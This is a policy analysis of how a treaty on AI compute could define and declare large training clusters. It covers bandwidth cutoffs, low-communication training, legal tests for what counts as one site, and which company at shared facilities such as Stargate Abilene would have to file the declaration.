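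The main technical weakness is that quality falls as the number of separate sites grows. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the training compute, and that 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single cluster for the same result. *SPICE* (2026), for example, limits this loss by having each site exchange fewer numbers with more partners, but unlike the methods above, it had no published run at the scale of Covenant-72B.

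### What the experiments imply for a cutoff

Suppose the operator of the two 60,000-chip halls removes the 400 Gbit/s cable and trains a trillion-parameter model with a DiLoCo-style method. If the halls exchange all the parameters at 16 bits once every 20 minutes, the traffic in each direction is:

10^12 × 16 bits ÷ 1,200 seconds ≈ 13 Gbit/s

With Covenant-72B's compression it would be about 0.2 Gbit/s. Either figure is below every cutoff in the draft definitions, so the American texts would not require the operator to report either hall. If Epoch AI's estimate of the quality loss applies evenly to each doubling of sites, splitting the run in two would take about 14% more compute. That seems a modest increase for an operator who wants to avoid inspection.

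Nobody has published a low-communication run close to this size, so the 14% is an extrapolation and the true figure could be higher. But the cutoff is weak even if the figure is inexact. To stop this run, the drafters would have to set the limit below 0.2 Gbit/s, which is about the combined upload speed of three home connections and less than many offices have.

Epoch AI is less worried about networks of volunteers, because they lack chips. In late 2025 the largest active one performed about 9 × 10^17 operations per second in practice, about 1/300 as many as a leading AI data center. Although such projects were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest training runs, Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to gather a frontier amount of compute this decade. A treaty has to deal mainly with governments and large companies, which already own the chips and need only spread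 them out.

### Serving models and reinforcement learning

Once a model is trained, each request needs only the chips that hold one copy of it, so most of the traffic stays on the scale-up network. A cluster that produces 10,000 tokens of text a second, at 32 bits each, sends out 0.32 Mbit/s. In training, exchanging the gradient of a trillion-parameter model once over a 1 Mbit/s link would take six months. Video needs more bandwidth than text, and some operators split the work on each request between racks, which also requires fast links.

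*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that inspectors let, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but cap the group's connection to everything else at a rate high enough to send text but far too low to send gradients. Inspectors would need physical access and continued monitoring, but would not have to see the operator's code. The cap would limit what a declared site can do, so it could not determine which sites a state must declare.

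Reinforcement learning falls between serving and pretraining, the initial stage when a model learns from a huge body of text. The model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favor the better attempts. Producing the attempts is the same work as serving customers. The machines that do it send back text and need new parameters only occasionally, because they can use a version a few updates old.

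Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run has already divided training this way over the internet, coordinating more than 800 machines to further train a 32-billion-parameter model. The machines producing attempts used four times as much computing as those updating the model. Sending one of the machines producing attempts a fresh copy of a model that size, at 16 bits per parameter, takes under nine minutes at 1 Gbit/s.

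An operator could therefore keep a small cluster with fast links for the updates and put most of the chips in places that no network test would cover. A cutoff designed around pretraining will cover less as more of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap would also hinder this split if it were low enough, because distant machines could not receive new parameters in reasonable time.

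### The missing study

Many proposals rely on a bandwidth limit, but Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the literature up to April 2026 and found no quantitative analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training while still permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Such a limit is hard to set because many simulations run on scientific supercomputers also need fast links between machines.

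Ansari discusses a proposal that came out of a request for comment by the Bureau of Industry and Security. It would limit communication between chips to less than 1 gigabyte per second (8 Gbit/s) outside a pre-authorized group. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter model across four regions with less bandwidth than that for each entire site. Ansari rates restrictions built into chips as speculative and limits on a site's external network as feasible in the near term.

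The experiments with low-communication training measure how little bandwidth training can use, but not how much other kinds of computing need, so they do not fill the gap. They suggest that there may be no such limit, at least for an operator willing to accept some loss of efficiency.

### Alternatives to a speed cutoff

A treaty could limit bandwidth per unit of compute rather than bandwidth alone. An H100 has 400 Gbit/s of scale-out bandwidth. A Rubin chip has four times the bandwidth and about four times the 16-bit speed, so its ratio is about the same, though by TPP it is less than half the H100's. The customer-service cluster with two ports per server has only 25 Gbit/s per H100. A limit on this ratio should stay useful longer than a fixed speed limit, because ordinary ports will eventually exceed 300 Gbit/s. The ratio helps identify hardware built for conventional training, but an operator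 can deliberately stay under the limit by fitting slower adapters, and low-communication training works at a small fraction of the normal ratio.

Bisection bandwidth is a better guide to where one conventional cluster ends and the next begins, because a single cable barely affects it and splitting ports doesn't change it. However, inspectors would need a complete wiring plan to calculate it, and the result depends on the topology. Halving a cube-shaped torus of 4,096 chips cuts 512 links, whereas halving a full-speed fat tree of the same size, with one link of the same speed per chip, cuts the equivalent of 2,048, even though both can train large models.

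The simplest option is to have no network test and count every AI chip on a site. Inspectors could apply it without examining any network switches. Like the MIRI draft, it adds up the chips of unrelated tenants, though it leaves out the ordinary servers around those chips. It also doesn't count chips on different sites together.

The table shows how three of these tests would treat 120,000 H100s under a threshold of 10^20 operations per second. The bisection column assumes that a cluster must have at least 1% of the bisection bandwidth of a full-speed network.

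| Arrangement | Chain of links over 300 Gbit/s | Bisection bandwidth | All chips on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hall, full-speed network | Declared | Declared | Declared |
| Two halls on one site, one 400 Gbit/s cable | Declared | Not declared | Declared |
| Two halls on one site, one 25 Gbit/s link | Not declared | Not declared | Declared |
| Two sites in different cities, one 25 Gbit/s link | Not declared | Not declared | Not declared |

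The 25 Gbit/s link in the last two rows would be enough for the trillion-parameter run described above, even without compression. Only one of the three tests, counting every chip on the site, covers the second of those halls, and none covers the two cities.

A treaty could still use fast links to bring distant sites into a cluster's chip total, but it should never exclude chips on the same site because their links are slow. For distant sites with slow links, the drafters would need something like MIRI's test of whether chips work together, even though that is hard to verify.

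## Legal tests for what counts as one place

No cutoff on link speed reliably shows where one computing facility ends, so a treaty has to rely more on location. The drafts so far leave unclear whether one location means a building or a campus. Regulators in other fields have already had to decide when separate structures count as one place. US export officials measure a volume, EU officials count groups of structures, US air-pollution regulators check whether structures are adjacent and under common control, and nuclear inspectors use a boundary that the state declares.

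### A box of 41,600 cubic feet

The United States restricts exports of chips and parts for supercomputers in China and some other countries, so it has to define a supercomputer. In the text in force on 11 August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* sets two conditions:

- The system has a theoretical maximum of at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers.
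- All of that capacity fits within an envelope of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

A note converts the volume to floor space using racks 6.5 feet high, which gives 6,400 square feet (about 600 square meters), enough for 400 racks standing side by side. The envelope may include the empty floor between racks, and adjacent floors if the machine occupies more than one.

About 3,000 H100s reach either figure. At 32 to a rack, they fill 94 racks, so they fit easily. The threshold is about 1/34 of the 10^20 in the American AI texts, and almost any hall built for training large models would exceed it.

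An export officer can use the definition to determine whether a supercomputer is present, but not where it ends. A hall of 60,000 H100s holds enough chips for 20 such machines, and the text doesn't specify whether an inspector should count one or 20, or whether the building next door is part of the same machine. The word "system" helps a little. The Bureau defines a system as items that "operate together to perform a function", so the servers of unrelated tenants would not be counted together. But inspectors would then face the same difficulty as with MIRI's test of whether chips work together.

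An operator could avoid the definition by spreading out the racks, because it is really a limit on density:

6,400 square feet ÷ 92 racks ≈ 70 square feet per rack

If every 32-chip rack had about 70 square feet of floor, no envelope of the legal size would hold enough chips to reach the threshold. A cluster of 101,000 H100s would then need about 220,000 square feet, which one large building can provide. The text does not specify the envelope's shape, so an official might try to draw one that winds around the racks and leaves out the aisles. Racks of 72 Rubin chips would each need at least 156 square feet, because 41 or fewer of them are enough to reach the threshold. Chips designed only for low-precision numbers might have almost no 64-bit or 32-bit capacity, in which case a hall full of them would not count.

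To apply this rule, an inspector would need a scaled floor plan and would have to walk through the hall to check that the plan is accurate. A map would not help, because the racks are indoors.

### The EU's "group of structures"

Since 2024, operators of data centers in the EU have had to report on their energy use every year. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) applies to data centers with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW), which corresponds to roughly 500 H100s. Installed IT power demand is the combined nominal power of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms.

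A data center can be "one structure or a group of structures", and either way the operator files one report for it. Data centers in different physical locations need separate reports, as do data centers on the same campus, which the regulation's preamble describes as a facility that houses more than one data center.

The regulation does not explain how to tell a single data center made up of several structures from a campus with several data centers. The two neighboring buildings with 60,000 H100s each could be either. This hardly matters at the 500 kW threshold, because each building draws about 60 megawatts (MW), 120 times that amount. Only small operators gain from the ambiguity. One with 800 kW of equipment split evenly between two sheds could call them two 400 kW data centers and report neither. If a treaty used the same wording with a 100 MW threshold, the owner of the 120,000 chips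 could also avoid reporting by calling each building a separate data center.

The definition would also cover every ordinary data center above the threshold, even those without AI chips. But it handles mixed buildings sensibly. If a building's main purpose is something else, such as offices, the operator counts only the floor area of the computer rooms and the equipment that serves them. If a cooling system serves the whole building, the operator counts a share of that system's floor area. A treaty could use the same method for a cluster in the basement of a university's engineering department.

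Operators give their location as a code for the local administrative unit, which is roughly a municipality, so an inspector could not find the building from the report alone. They also report total floor area, which would be more useful. If a state declared 30,000 square meters and satellite images showed two identical buildings of that size behind one fence, inspectors would have a reason to ask about the second.

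### Contiguous or adjacent, and under common control

Under the US Clean Air Act, a company that wants to build a "major" source of pollution needs a stricter permit than it would for a minor one. Whether a source is major depends on which engines and chimneys regulators add together, much as the size of a cluster depends on which chips they add together. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) combines activities into a single source if they meet three conditions:

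- They "belong to the same industrial grouping", which means that they share a two-digit industry code.
- They are "located on one or more contiguous or adjacent properties".
- They are "under the control of the same person (or persons under common control)".

The last two resemble the CWC's requirements that a plant site be in one place and under one operational control. "Contiguous" properties touch each other. "Adjacent" has caused far more trouble, because the regulations define it only for oil and gas.

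*Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review and Title V Source Determinations* (Idsal, 2019), a memorandum from an acting assistant administrator of the EPA, traces the dispute. When the agency wrote the test in 1980, it considered asking how much the activities depended on one another, but decided that this would require too many detailed judgments and used the industry code instead. It also declined to set a specific distance, although it said that sites many miles apart along a pipeline should not count as one source.

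Officials soon began to consider functional links anyway. In 1981 they decided that two General Motors operations a mile apart were adjacent because they shared a production line and had their own railroad between them. In 2012 a federal appeals court rejected that approach in a case involving Summit Petroleum, holding that "adjacent" refers only to physical distance. The EPA then followed the ruling only in the states under that court, until a second appeals court struck down the policy in 2014 because it applied different criteria in different regions.

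The 2019 memorandum adopted the narrower reading for every industry except oil and gas. Properties are adjacent if they are nearby, side by side or neighboring, even if a strip of land such as a right of way separates them. Functional links no longer matter. The EPA still set no fixed distance. States that run their own approved permit programs need not follow the memorandum. For oil and gas, a 2016 rule treats sites as adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. The EPA required shared equipment because unrelated oil and gas sites are often that close together.

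The narrower reading is more predictable but makes splitting easier. The National Tribal Air Association's *Fact Sheet on EPA's Interpreting "Adjacent" for New Source Review* (2018) objected to the draft because companies could separate their sources, classify them as minor and avoid the stricter permits.

An AI treaty that used the word "adjacent" without defining it would be open to the same dispute, over a fiber link instead of a railroad. If the company built its second hall across town, a suspicious government could cite the 1981 decision to argue that the halls are adjacent because a fast link joins them, and the company could cite the 2012 ruling to argue that they are not. The functional reading also does not limit distance, since a fiber link can join halls 100 km apart. It seems better to use the location test only for distance and a separate test for links.

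Idsal also discourages regulators from reopening old decisions for companies that treated several operations as one source, so that cuts in one place offset new emissions in another, and later ask to have them treated as separate. A treaty needs a similar rule, or an operator could describe two buildings as one campus in its planning application and as two facilities in its declaration.

### The San Antonio case

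Environmental groups and two companies are now arguing over where to draw the boundary around data centers in San Antonio, Texas. Vantage, a data center developer, and VoltaGrid, a power company, have built two campuses there with 423 MW of gas-fired generation and 151 diesel backup generators. In a legal notice sent in July, Environmental Integrity Project (2026), a nonprofit, alleges that the companies obtained four minor-source permits by treating each data center and the power plant beside it as separate sources. In San Antonio, where ozone levels exceed federal standards, a source is major if it could emit 50 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

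According to the notice, each campus is a single source because its data center and power plant are on the same property and the companies' partnership controls both. The power plant exists only to serve the data center, so it takes the data center's industry code. The notice also argues that the parts exceed the limits even when regulators count them separately, so the court might find a violation without deciding where the boundary lies.

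WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged* (2026), an alert for the law firm's clients, says it is a novel question whether a data center and its dedicated power plant form one source. It advises developers to study the issue early and keep records that support their choice. The groups sued in September. Mehta's *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits* (2026) reports that in November the developers argued that the law allowing private groups to bring such suits is unconstitutional. If the developers win on that point, the case could end with no ruling on the boundary.

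Operators can also get advice on staying below the threshold from the regulator itself. Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers*, another law firm's summary, reports that the EPA's web page for the industry includes information on how to keep regulators from counting nearby sites under common control together. That is legitimate under a domestic permit system that aims to speed up construction. A treaty body would have the opposite aim, but operators would hire the same lawyers to help them stay below its threshold.

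Applied to AI, the three conditions would treat the two neighboring buildings as one site. Like the CWC's definition of a plant site, they would miss a second building across town or under a tenant's control. An inspector could check the distance between buildings on a map, but she would need to see contracts to determine who controls each one. She would also need to know whether a power plant next door belongs to the site, since its meters could help her check how many chips are running.

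### A boundary that the state declares

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear facilities. Many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and wider access. Article 2 of the version for a group of EU members, the *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*, requires "a general description of each building on each site", including its use, and a map.

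The model text for these protocols defines a site as the area the state marks out in the design information for a nuclear facility. The site must also include co-located installations that provide or use essential services, such as waste treatment. The state therefore sets the boundary but cannot exclude these installations.

States still have a reason to draw site boundaries tightly, because the protocol gives inspectors access to any place on a site. To compensate, the model text lets the agency ask about places outside the boundary that might be functionally related to the work inside, and the state must make every reasonable effort to answer. The agency can therefore ask what goes on in a distant building without first deciding whether it is part of the site, a kind of question the EPA spent decades trying to settle by interpreting the word "adjacent".

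Under an AI version, a state would submit a map of each campus showing the data halls, substations, cooling plant and offices. Inspectors could compare it with satellite images before traveling, and a building missing from the map would be evidence of a false declaration. Of the four methods, this one is the easiest to check with a map.

A perimeter drawn by the state is a poor way to decide whether a site is covered. In the nuclear case, the duty to declare comes from the nuclear material, so where the state draws the line affects only what inspectors can see. If an AI treaty applied a threshold of 10^20 operations per second to each declared perimeter, a state could draw separate perimeters around two neighboring buildings so that neither reached the threshold.

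### Options for an AI treaty

Drafters could draw the boundary around a building, a parcel of land, a circle of fixed radius or a perimeter that the state declares.

| Boundary | Likely disputes | Cheapest way around it | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Whether halls joined by a corridor are one building | Put the chips in two buildings | A map or satellite image |
| Parcel | Roads, leases and subdivided plots | Hold the next plot through another company | A map and land records |
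| Fixed radius | Where to measure from, and whether to link sites in a chain | Build just outside the radius | A map |
| Declared perimeter | Whether the state left something out | Draw two perimeters on one campus | The state's map and satellite images |

The building rule would cause the fewest arguments, but it is the easiest to evade because large sites often have several buildings. Buildings are more useful as entries in a declaration, as in the Additional Protocol.

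A parcel rule covers the whole campus, but the owner can change the parcel by subdividing it or transferring part of it to a subsidiary. Ownership is also a poor guide in China, where urban land belongs to the state and companies hold rights to use it. Drafters could avoid both problems by treating all adjoining land as one place, whoever holds it, even if a road or similar strip separates it. However, this would count the chips of unrelated companies in one business park together. The rule can also leave out part of an operation. For example, the AI company xAI powers a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, from a plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026).

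A fixed radius is the clearest test for operators, but they can avoid it by building a second hall just outside the limit. If the limit were 1 km, placing the hall 1.1 km away would add about 5 microseconds to the time a signal takes, which makes little difference to a training run. A larger radius is harder to avoid but covers more unrelated sites. A quarter-mile circle covers about half a square kilometer, while a 10 km circle covers 314. If sites could also be linked in chains, as machines are under the American cluster definitions, a district full of data centers could count as one facility. Requiring shared equipment, as the oil and gas rule does, would prevent that, but operators could then deliberately avoid sharing equipment so that their sites were counted separately.

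A declared perimeter takes more staff time because the treaty body has to review each map. But the parties can settle most disputes before the first inspection, and the boundary can follow the site's actual layout.

The most workable text would probably combine two of these tests. Every AI chip on adjoining land would count toward the threshold, even if a road ran between the plots. The state would then draw a perimeter that had to include all the buildings with those chips, along with their substations and cooling plant, and the treaty body could ask about linked sites elsewhere.

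Better wording for the location test would not stop an operator from putting half of its chips across town. A lower threshold would make splitting them up more expensive. The owner of 120,000 H100s would need 12 separate sites to keep each one below 10^19 operations per second, and 119 to keep each one below 10^18.

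## Who controls a shared facility

Whatever boundary the drafters choose, some company has to tell its government what is inside. At a large AI data center, as many as six parties may have a claim to the same cluster:

- The landowner, who may also arrange the power supply.
- The developer, who puts up the building and may keep it.
- The facility operator, who runs the power, cooling and security.
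- The chip owner. This may be a special-purpose company, which investors set up to borrow money, buy the chips and lease them out.
- The cloud provider, which rents out computing on the chips.
- The customer, which decides what jobs to run.

One company can fill several of these roles, and a role can pass from one company to another while the machines keep running.

### The parties at Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion building program involving the AI developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Its main site is a campus in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, updated on 1 November 2026, estimates that the campus's eight buildings hold about 1.02 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 127,000 each. At that size, each building passes the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, so the companies could not avoid a declaration by treating the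 buildings separately, but they could still dispute which of them should file it.

| Role | Company at Abilene |
|---|---|
| Finding the land and supplying power | Lancium |
| Owning the buildings | Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital |
| Lending money for construction | JPMorgan |
| Running the facility | Probably Crusoe |
| Leasing the buildings | Oracle, for 15 years |
| Owning the chips and renting out computing | Oracle |
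| Running the jobs | OpenAI |

Most of these details come from press reports. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) describes how Lancium and Crusoe divide the work, and TechSpot reports JPMorgan's $9.6 billion in loans. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes a report that calls Crusoe and Blue Owl the site's owners, so it is unclear whether Lancium has any claim to the land. According to the same report, the company named Stargate had not invested in the site.

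In its one relevant statement, Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings "to the customer". Epoch AI takes this to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use. It describes Oracle as the owner of the chips, not the operator of the facility, and does not name the operator.

An inspector could not rely on the lease to find out who uses the chips, because the company that signs it may not be the one using them. Tom's Hardware reports that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease instead of OpenAI.

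The companies' roles at a second Stargate site, in Milam County, Texas, are less clear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists SoftBank as the future owner of the hardware and its subsidiary SB Energy as the builder and operator. But Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI would design and operate a Texas data center, presumably this one, on a long lease from SoftBank. Both accounts could be right if SB Energy runs the power and cooling while OpenAI runs the computers. A treaty that says only "the operator" would leave the two companies to dispute which of them it means.

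### Control, possession and nationality

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reads the CWC's "one operational control" as responsibility for budget, profits and production planning. This works well when divisions of one company hold all three responsibilities. But at Abilene, Oracle is presumably responsible for the computing service's budget and profits, while OpenAI plans what the chips produce.

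American chemical companies must also fill in separate boxes for owner and operator. BIS's *The Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook* (2025) defines the operator as the person "in charge of the daily operations" and the owner as the person who "owns or possesses" the site. Under those definitions, Oracle might count as an owner alongside Crusoe, because it possesses the buildings as a tenant.

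The choice also affects whether neighboring facilities count as one site. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft has partnered with Crusoe on a 900-megawatt site next to the Abilene campus. Under the CWC's wording, the site and the campus would be one plant site if Crusoe has operational control of both, but two if control lies with the companies that run the computers.

The 2023 executive order required anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster to report it. At Abilene, Oracle acquired the chips. Crusoe arguably developed the cluster, if a cluster includes the building around it, and OpenAI might possess it in some sense once Oracle has delivered it. Using three verbs makes it likely that at least one company would have to report a cluster, but it could also lead to three reports on the same one. Because each report had to include the cluster's location, the government could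 probably have matched them.

Under the 2024 proposed rule, a "covered U.S. person" included a company's foreign branches, which are offices of the company itself. A subsidiary is a separate company, often incorporated abroad. The law firm Steptoe noted that the rule did not mention subsidiaries of US companies, which suggested that it did not cover them. If so, an American company could have avoided the rule for a foreign cluster by transferring the cluster to a local subsidiary.

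Steptoe's summary also lists "entities located within the United States" among those covered, but the Federal Register text covers only individuals on the basis of location. If a foreign company had a cluster in Virginia, the site manager would therefore be covered but would not have acquired anything, and the company would have no duty.

### Four hard cases

Each case in the table has 120,000 H100s in total, and the threshold is 10^20 operations per second, or about 101,000 H100s. In the CWC column, whoever runs the computers has operational control.

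| Case | CWC's operational control | 2023 order | 2024 proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms with 60,000 chips each in one rented hall, on separate networks | Nobody declares | Nobody declares | Nobody declares |
| One firm with 40,000 chips in each of three landlords' halls across a city, joined by 400 Gbit/s links | Nobody declares | Nobody declares | The firm, if the links are "data center networking" |
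| One cloud provider's cluster, rented to many customers | The provider | The provider, and possibly a very large customer too | The provider, and possibly a very large customer too |
| An American company's cluster in Malaysia | Malaysia, using the company's information | The company, if the order applied abroad | The company if it uses a branch, nobody if it uses a subsidiary |

In a colocation hall, the landlord supplies space, power and cooling, and tenants bring their own machines. If two tenants are unrelated and neither has a cluster above the threshold, leaving them out weakens the treaty only a little. It weakens the treaty much more if both rent their chips to the same customer, whose combined total could exceed the threshold.

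If the treaty treated the landlord as the party with operational control, it would again cover the hall, as one site with 120,000 chips. But a landlord may know only how much power each tenant draws, so it would have to ask the tenants what they had installed. If the tenants instead shared a fast switch, the American definitions might count their machines as one cluster, yet neither tenant would possess more than half of it.

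Chemical parks have long dealt with shared sites. At Chemelot, a Dutch park, an environmental permit sets the boundary of the whole site, and each company must find out which of the common rules apply to its own activities. A data center landlord could similarly supply the site map and a list of tenants, and each tenant would report its own machines. Schedule 2 declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention already allow this much detail, since they name an operator for each plant as well as for the site.

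In this example, one firm runs a cluster spread across several landlords' halls. No landlord has more than 40,000 chips in its hall, and none has any reason to know about the others. A rule that relied on landlords would therefore miss the cluster even if all of them answered honestly. British practice under the Chemical Weapons Convention has the same limit, since the UK government tells companies that each electronic declaration should cover a single site. The firm that runs the chips can add them up, but the treaty would have to require it to report a total across sites.

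When many customers share a cluster, the cloud provider is the natural party to declare it, because the provider stays in place as customers come and go. If renting counted as possession, customers would also have to report the chips they rent. An official could then count the same chips twice. For example, if one customer rented 110,000 of a provider's 120,000 chips for three months, the official could mistakenly add the two figures and record 230,000. Without any report from the customer, though, the government would know the cluster's size but not who was using most of it.

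Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the state where a private plant is located normally declares it, whoever owns the company. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that a state must regulate activities on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control. A government-owned cluster on a military base abroad could therefore concern two states. When CWC inspectors visit one state's facility on another's territory, the first state counts as the inspected party, and the host state may send its own escorts.

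States could also report clusters according to the nationality of the company running them, if every state adopted that rule. The United States would report clusters run by an American company's Malaysian branch, Malaysia would report those run by a subsidiary incorporated there, and only one state would report each cluster. However, a company incorporated in a state outside the treaty could run a cluster in Virginia that no state had to report. When a company ran a cluster abroad, inspectors would also depend on one government for the paperwork and another for permission to enter.

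Territory seems the better main rule, but it would miss clusters in states that have not joined. Nationality could fill that gap if the treaty made each party declare the clusters that its companies and their subsidiaries run in non-member states. The territorial government would still declare clusters in member states, since applying both rules everywhere would count the Malaysian cluster twice.

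This would go further than the CWC. The text on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site requires each state to extend its criminal law to its nationals' activities anywhere in the world, but only for natural persons (human beings). Companies fall under the provision on activities within a state's territory or jurisdiction.

### The state declares and the company files

Under the CWC, each state must submit the declaration, pass laws that bind companies on its territory, and set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW, the treaty body. Companies never answer directly to the OPCW. The OPCW stresses national laws partly because its inspections cover private companies as well as government facilities.

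India and the United States both collect the information in two steps. In India, the plant site fills in the forms and the National Authority sends them on, according to NACWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*. American companies file with BIS, which forwards the site's information to the OPCW. The deadlines for Schedule 2 chemicals leave the government time to check:

| Declaration | Company files with BIS | State files with the OPCW |
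|---|---|---|
| Last year's activity | By 28 February | Within 90 days of the end of the year, so about 31 March |
| Next year's planned activity | By 3 September | At least 60 days before the year begins, so about 2 November |
| An addition to the plan | 15 days before it starts | 5 days before it starts |

The main benefit of making governments responsible for declarations is that the treaty body would not have to decide whether Crusoe, Oracle or OpenAI should have filed one for Abilene. If none arrived, the United States would be in breach. Each government could also fit the duty into its own property and company law, which matters because ownership has different legal meanings in Texas and China.

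The OPCW likewise directs its questions to the state. If a gap in a declaration leaves it unclear whether inspectors may visit a facility, and the state has not replied within 90 days, OPCW staff inform the Executive Council. A company gains nothing by using its landlord to delay an answer, as long as its own government wants one.

Even if the state makes the declaration, it must still choose which company has to report to it. The American regulation, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Who submits declarations, reports, and advance notifications*, makes "the owner, operator, or senior management official" responsible. That can work at a factory, where these people usually know each other. At a shared facility with six separate companies, each might assume that another had filed.

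A declaration can also go missing when a facility is sold. When an American chemical site changes hands, the notice to the government must state whether the new owner will file for the whole year or each owner will cover its own part, and whether the sale affects operational control of any part of the site, according to the regulation on eCFR. AI campuses would need a similar rule. For example, Pau and Vaughan report in *Power Developer Behind OpenAI's Stargate Data Center* that Lancium was in talks to sell a stake, which could change the ownership at Abilene without changing who runs the chips.

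### The case for the operator

An operator is on site every day, knows what equipment it runs and can let inspectors in, while a special-purpose company that owns chips may have no staff. Requiring the operator to declare the machines also means that one party is responsible for declaring each set, even if investors resell the building or refinance the chips.

The treaty would have to define the operator as the company that controls the computers, because the company that runs the cooling may not know what the chips are doing. One possible test is which company can assign the chips to users and cut off their access. At Abilene, that is probably Oracle. In some rentals the customer takes over the machines completely, and the operator's duty would then have to pass to the customer during the rental. The company running the building should still have to supply maps and power readings and admit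 inspectors.

### Adding owners and large customers

Chip owners can supply a second list. They know how many chips they bought, and a lender that accepts them as collateral will presumably want to know where the chips are. If an owner reports 50,000 chips at an address where the operator declares 40,000, inspectors have a reason to visit. Owners would also report chips stored in a warehouse that have no operator yet.

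The CWC already requires states to give more names where the danger is greater. For a former chemical weapons factory, the state must name the owners and every company that has operated it since 1946, according to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*.

Customers know whether the chips they rent in different places are working on the same job, but owners and operators may not. A developer could rent 40,000 H100s from each of three cloud providers and train one model on all of them, and each provider would truthfully report a cluster under the threshold. Requiring customers to report this would work only if they were honest, so providers should also have to name any customer renting more than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents. The government could then add up each customer's rentals across providers.

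These extra duties would require cloud providers to disclose their largest customers, who may regard the scale of their computing as a trade secret. The added lists could also inflate the totals, since a chip's owner, operator and user might each report it.

BIS avoids a similar problem by separating declarations from reports. A company that trades in the listed chemicals but does not make or use them above the thresholds files a report on its imports and exports. The government uses the report for the national total but does not send the company's details to the OPCW, and the company does not face routine inspections. An AI treaty could similarly have owners and customers file reports, which the government would use to check the operator's declaration. Only the declaration would count toward the facility's capacity.

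All the reports would need to use the same identifier for the site. Data Center Map's *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus* lists the Abilene campus under three names, one from each of Crusoe, Lancium and Stargate. If each company reported the campus under its own name, it could appear in the records as three sites.

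## Cloud regions and campuses with several buildings

An inspector may know who operates a set of machines but not where to go. Cloud providers sell computing by region, and a region has no address. AI developers are also building single campuses far above the American threshold and linking some of them across several states.

### What a cloud region contains

A cloud customer picks a region and sometimes an availability zone within it, but normally not a building. The table covers Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and Microsoft's Azure. The figures come from Microsoft's *What are availability zones?* and AWS's *Availability Zones*.

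| | AWS | Azure |
|---|---|---|
| What a zone contains | One or more data centers | One or more data centers |
| Distance between zones in a region | Up to about 100 km | Typically several km, usually under 100 km |
| Delay between zones | Under 10 milliseconds | Target of under about 2 milliseconds for a round trip |
| Connection between zones | Dedicated fiber | "High-performance network" |

Cloud providers separate the zones within a region so that one fire or power cut does not stop a customer's service. AWS zones do not share generators or cooling equipment, and AWS designs them to draw power from separate substations. By contrast, the plants on a site under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) stand together and share utilities. A treaty that used a similar site rule would therefore count each separate plot of land in a region as its own facility.

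Most machines in a region work on unrelated jobs, for customers who want computing nearby and a backup not too far away. An inspector can't tell from a region's name which machines work on the same job, or even which building a customer is using. Azure numbers the zones within a region differently for different customers, so one customer's zone 2 can be another's zone 3. For some services, Microsoft chooses the zones, and some Azure regions have no zones. If large customers had to report the chips they rent, two of them could truthfully report chips in "zone 1" and mean different buildings, so the provider would have to supply the physical location.

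AI chips in a region may also share buildings with ordinary servers. In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues ask states to avoid this in declared facilities, because sharing might make it harder to check what the chips are doing. They concede in their notes that the inconvenience of separating the machines could outweigh the benefit.

A network test would not isolate the AI chips either. AWS connects all the zones in a region with high-bandwidth fiber. If those links run at over 300 Gbit/s, machines throughout the region could count as one cluster under the 2024 proposed rule. The provider would then have to report the cluster once the region's AI chips together exceeded 10^20 operations per second, even if no job ever used more than a few hundred of them.

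### How current AI campuses are laid out

Epoch AI keeps records of 96 AI data centers. It defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run AI hardware and share a hardware owner or facility operator. It sets no hard limit on the distance between buildings but uses 10 km as a rule of thumb. The buildings need not share a network, so an entry does not show whether a data center's chips form one cluster.

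The table lists the five largest sites by computing capacity in November 2026. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from 8-bit speed, according to its *Methodology*, so the last column compares each site with 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits, or about 50,500 H100s.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment | Multiple of 10^20 at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | 22 |
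| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | 20 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | 16 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW | 15 |
| Pryor (North), Oklahoma | Google | 637,000 | Under 473 MW | 13 |

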